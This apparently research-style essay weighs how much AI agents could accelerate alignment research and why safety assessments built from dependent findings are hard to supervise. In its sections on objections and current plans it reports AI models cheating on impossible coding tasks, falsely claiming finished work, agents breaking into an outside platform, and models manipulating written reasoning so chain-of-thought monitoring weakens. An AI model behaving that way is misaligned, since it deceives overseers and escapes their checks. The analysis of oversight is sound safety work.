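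Nobody has measured s for alignment, and we couldn't infer it from a total speed-up alone. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) reports METR's estimate that the pace of AI improvements at Anthropic doubled in a year, largely because AI sped up internal development. Even if agents caused the whole doubling, they could have done all the work twice as fast, or 56% of it ten times as fast and the rest no faster. The estimate also covers AI development in general, not alignment specifically.

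Safety work also has to keep up with AI development, which agents would speed up too. Suppose that s is 0.8 for research on making models more capable and 0.5 for alignment, with k = 10 for both. Agents would then speed up capabilities research 3.6 times and alignment research only 1.8 times. Alignment would fall behind even though its pace had nearly doubled. The shares are invented, but there is some reason to expect a gap in this direction. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes that current training methods generally improve easily measured skills faster than hard-to-measure ones, and Carlsmith thinks capabilities research has many tasks with a simple score.

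### Where the formula breaks down

Agents may also speed up insight. Africa expected them to roughly double the pace at which researchers turn vague concerns into precise questions. If insight and judgement go twice as fast and synthesis ten times as fast, the total speed-up rises from 1.8 to 3.3 when s is 0.5, and from 3.6 to 5.6 when s is 0.8. The 3.3 and 5.6 figures are above the ceilings in the table, which apply only if the remaining work never gets faster.

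The formula also assumes that tasks are done one after another. If synthesis and insight work can proceed in parallel, the programme takes as long as the slower of the two. With five years of each, it takes five years with or without agents, because agents speed up only the synthesis. With eight years of synthesis and two of insight, agents cut the total from eight years to two.

A bigger problem is that nobody can predict how long an insight will take, and a plan based on the average would miss the risk of a long delay. Suppose the insight takes one year with a probability of 90% and eleven years with a probability of 10%, for an average of two years. If agents cut the synthesis from eight years to 0.8, the programme usually shrinks from 9 years to 1.8. But one time in ten it shrinks only from 19 years to 11.8, and everything that depends on the missing idea has to wait.

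People also have to supervise the agents. According to OpenAI, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful agent tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. Suppose checking and correcting the agents' synthesis takes people a quarter of the time that doing it themselves would. With s = 0.8 and k = 10, the speed-up then falls from 3.6 to 2.1, and the ceiling from 5 to 2.5.

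Finally, k may be lower for safety work than for other research. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #194*, a weekly newsletter, that GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks. If that is correct, a company that measured k on ordinary engineering would overestimate how much the same model could do in alignment research.

### Why combining evidence is hard to supervise

The calculation treats synthesis as the part that agents can safely take over, but Bowkis and colleagues give a reason to doubt this. A safety assessment looks like synthesis because it combines many findings, most of them already written up. They consider it one of the hardest tasks to supervise because the findings are not independent.

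An invented example shows how much this matters. Before seeing any evidence, a company thinks a model is as likely to be safe as not, so the odds are 1 to 1. Agents then produce three findings, each five times as likely to appear if the model is safe as if it isn't. If the findings are independent, the company can multiply:

1 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 125, so the odds are 125 to 1, or about 99%.

But if all three analysed the same set of answers from the same model, the second and third only repeat the first. The company then has one finding, which gives odds of 5 to 1 that the model is safe. The estimated chance that it is unsafe is about 17% instead of 0.8%. Each finding is correct in both cases, so a reviewer who checked them one at a time would find nothing wrong.

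Bowkis and colleagues describe a less visible kind of overlap. Ten papers each provide evidence that a model is not scheming, but all ten assume the persona selection model, a theory on which a model's behaviour depends on the character it adopts from those it learned in training. Suppose that there is a 10% chance that this theory is wrong, and that if it is, the tests would give reassuring results whether or not the model was safe. With n such papers, the odds of safety are

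1 / (0.9 × (1/5)^n + 0.1).

Three papers give odds of about 9.3 to 1, or a probability of 90%. Ten papers give almost exactly 10 to 1, or 91%, and a thousand would give no more. If the company wrongly treated the ten papers as independent, it would calculate odds of nearly ten million to one.

Some connections between papers are harder to notice than a shared dataset. Agents built from the same model share training data and blind spots, human reviewers share biases, and a whole field can share a method. Bowkis and colleagues add that papers can be dependent as a group even when every pair of them is independent. The pattern of dependence can also change suddenly. If a new model learned to manipulate its own training, every paper that had ruled this out would fail at once.

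Individual findings can be wrong too. Training rewards agents for work that people approve of, so the remaining mistakes will tend to be the ones people don't notice. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing to the model that it is being tested. Agents also produce more work than people can review carefully, and eventually some of their arguments may be too unfamiliar for people to follow.

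Other sciences have recovered from long periods of bad judgement. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, until experiments and a better theory led them to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment can't rely on this kind of correction, because a company may not discover that its assessment was too optimistic until it has deployed a dangerous model.

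### Proposed remedies

Bowkis and colleagues see two main ways to train agents for such tasks. The first is to train them on something easier to check and hope that the skill carries over. For example, an agent trained to predict the results of existing honesty tests might become good at designing new ones. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty well, the agent learns to predict a bad measure. Researchers would also need a theory of how skills carry over, or some other way to check the agent's work on the harder task. Pachocki says that no satisfactory theory of this kind exists and that people are unlikely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI.

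The second is scalable oversight, which means helping people supervise work they couldn't judge unaided. Most proposals break a hard question into easier ones. Debate, for example, is meant to end in a single disputed point that a person can settle. Some of the smaller questions would still require judgement, such as how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model reveals about a normal one. The existing methods were also designed for arguments whose parts fit together by logic, and they have no good way to combine probabilities that depend on one another.

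Safety cases are structured arguments for safety used in industries such as aviation. Engineers who write them can partly address this problem by drawing a network that shows which evidence depends on which assumptions, then using it to calculate the overall probability. This would have solved the problem of the ten papers if somebody had thought to include the shared theory.

Bowkis and colleagues also suggest several experiments:

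- Test agents on forecasting questions whose answers are related, to see whether they combine related evidence correctly.
- Give non-experts a task that experts can judge, and measure how much each method of oversight helps them.
- Have one team use an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers, while another team tries to find them with an agent's help.
- Have an agent replace a large body of research with a few new studies that contain as much of its information as possible. A second agent then tries to predict the original conclusions from the new studies alone, and its success is the score.

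The last idea is a form of synthesis that researchers could measure, and it would also leave fewer papers to combine. Asking an agent to pick the most important papers would reduce the number too, but then people would have to trust its choice.

### Objections to the argument

Anthropic replies that the danger is smaller for failures with public benchmarks, because methods are scored on a benchmark rather than judged by a fallible person. That seems right for choosing between two ways to reduce sycophancy. But someone still has to judge what a better sycophancy score implies about a more capable model, and that step worries Bowkis and colleagues most.

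Another objection is that human research has the same faults. Bowkis and colleagues agree, but expect the errors in AI research to be harder to spot. Their reasons are plausible, but they don't measure the difference. They cite reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such a task in 29% of samples. People caught these failures, so the reports show that agents produce misleading work, but not that reviewers miss it. Automation could even reduce some kinds of overlap, because a company could have agents from several developers repeat every important experiment with different methods, which few human fields have the resources to do.

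Alignment also gets some safe feedback. After OpenAI's agents broke into the Hugging Face platform in July 2026, OpenAI paused some of its training and tightened its controls. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls today's models an almost endless source of insight into what can go wrong. Bowkis and colleagues can reply that learning from failures works only while the failures are survivable and fairly obvious. Current models often write down their bad intentions before acting on them, and a method that works on these models may not work on models that don't write them down.

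Carlsmith expects companies to put a lot of effort into finding better ways to evaluate research, for commercial reasons, but warns that the solutions might come too late for alignment. He also thinks people could let automated research run and intervene only when they see a problem, instead of approving each step in advance. This would greatly reduce the time spent checking, but it wouldn't protect against errors that people can't see.

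### What to fund under each answer

The formula gives a rough way to compare two investments. One makes agents ten times faster at synthesis, raising k from 10 to 100. The other leaves k at 10 and doubles the pace of insight and judgement.

| Share of synthesis | Speed-up now (k = 10) | Faster synthesis (k = 100) | Faster insight (k = 10) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| 0.8 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.6 |
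| 0.95 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 8.3 |

Faster synthesis is clearly the better investment only when almost all the work is synthesis. In that case, funders should pay for computing power and for search tools, including the kind of index that medicine has and alignment lacks. If synthesis is 50% or 80% of the work, conceptual work looks like the better investment, assuming money can double its pace. That is a large assumption, since Soares's attempts to get strong researchers to work faster together all failed.

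Replication is worth funding under either answer, but only some replications add much evidence. In the ten-paper example, an eleventh paper that made the same assumption would leave the probability of safety at 91%. One finding of the same strength that didn't depend on the theory would multiply the odds by five, to 50 to 1, raising the probability to 98%. So a funder should care more about how differently researchers did the studies than about how many studies agree.

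New benchmarks can turn work that requires judgement into work that agents can do by trial and error, which raises s. They are worth building where people know what they want to measure. If agents also design the benchmarks, a flaw in one will affect all the research that uses it, so benchmark design is probably a bad place to reduce human effort.

If checking is the main bottleneck, human review should get more funding. In the earlier example, where checking reduced the speed-up to 2.1, making the agents another ten times faster would raise it only to 2.5, while halving the checking time would raise it to 2.6. That time has to be saved through better tools or more reviewers, because people who hurry will miss more mistakes.

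If the obstacle is an idea that could arrive next year or in ten years, none of these investments guarantees success, and gaining more time matters most. A statement from employees of AI companies, which Clark reprinted, says that society may need "the option to buy time" and that the world lacks the technical and political tools to slow the whole field down.

### What the current plans assume

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) makes the most explicit distinction between work that agents can and can't do. In its list of research problems, it says that partly automating the search for alignment methods may be feasible for some subproblems but blocked for others, and it wants research to identify which. Its alignment team sketches safety cases to find gaps in current approaches. According to the team's research agenda, AISI expects that many of these gaps can become well-defined problems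 in existing fields. This approach assumes that people will ask the right questions and that alignment can then borrow a lot from other fields.

The institute also backs The Alignment Project, an international fund that awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round, an average of about £450,000 each, with a limit of £1 million. The fund supports researchers from many disciplines, which would help with recombination, but its *Our priority research areas* calls for substantial breakthroughs. The fund therefore seems to assume that alignment needs both new ideas and ideas from other fields.

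OpenAI's plan depends more on AI systems having new ideas. In *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, the first of the company's three main goals includes building an automated researcher and working with it on the alignment problem. Pachocki wants increasingly automated research to produce new insights, algorithms and theories, and to build up safety cases for more capable models. The company admits it doesn't yet know how to get safely to AI that fully drives its own improvement and remains aligned.

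One reason for urgency is that OpenAI checks its models mainly by monitoring the reasoning they write out before answering, and Pachocki reports that this is becoming less reliable. This is partly because models can now do more without written reasoning and are better at manipulating the reasoning they do write. If this continues, OpenAI will need a new way to check its models at about the time it hands them more of the research.

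OpenAI has also begun to ask for the kind of document that Bowkis and colleagues worry about. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring companies to have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. The paper treats full safety cases as an aspiration, because new abilities make AI models harder to analyse than aircraft. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced that the company had put its largest planned run on hold while staff gathered more evidence of alignment.

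At Anthropic, Chen and colleagues present automation as a way for safety research to keep pace with AI that increasingly builds itself. Amodei puts more weight on time in his essays. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if companies used it for alignment. His second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), says the right choices could make the risks very small. This suggests that he expects careful work along existing lines to achieve most of what is needed, though he doesn't rule out new ideas. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it.

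Anthropic has started to act on the plan by delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve security and alignment. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a LessWrong post that quotes the announcement, one reader asked whether the company had simply reached a natural break between models. Another pointed out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which would help if the shortage is of labour.

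The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, doubts that such measures buy enough time. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the group estimates that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because other research continues. Amodei also proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. The group estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, even with AI speeding up safety research.

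Part of this disagreement is about how much research fits into a year. With k = 10, two extra years would allow the equivalent of 3.6 years of unaided research if half the work is synthesis, and about seven years if four fifths is. They would add only two years of research toward an idea that agents can't help find.
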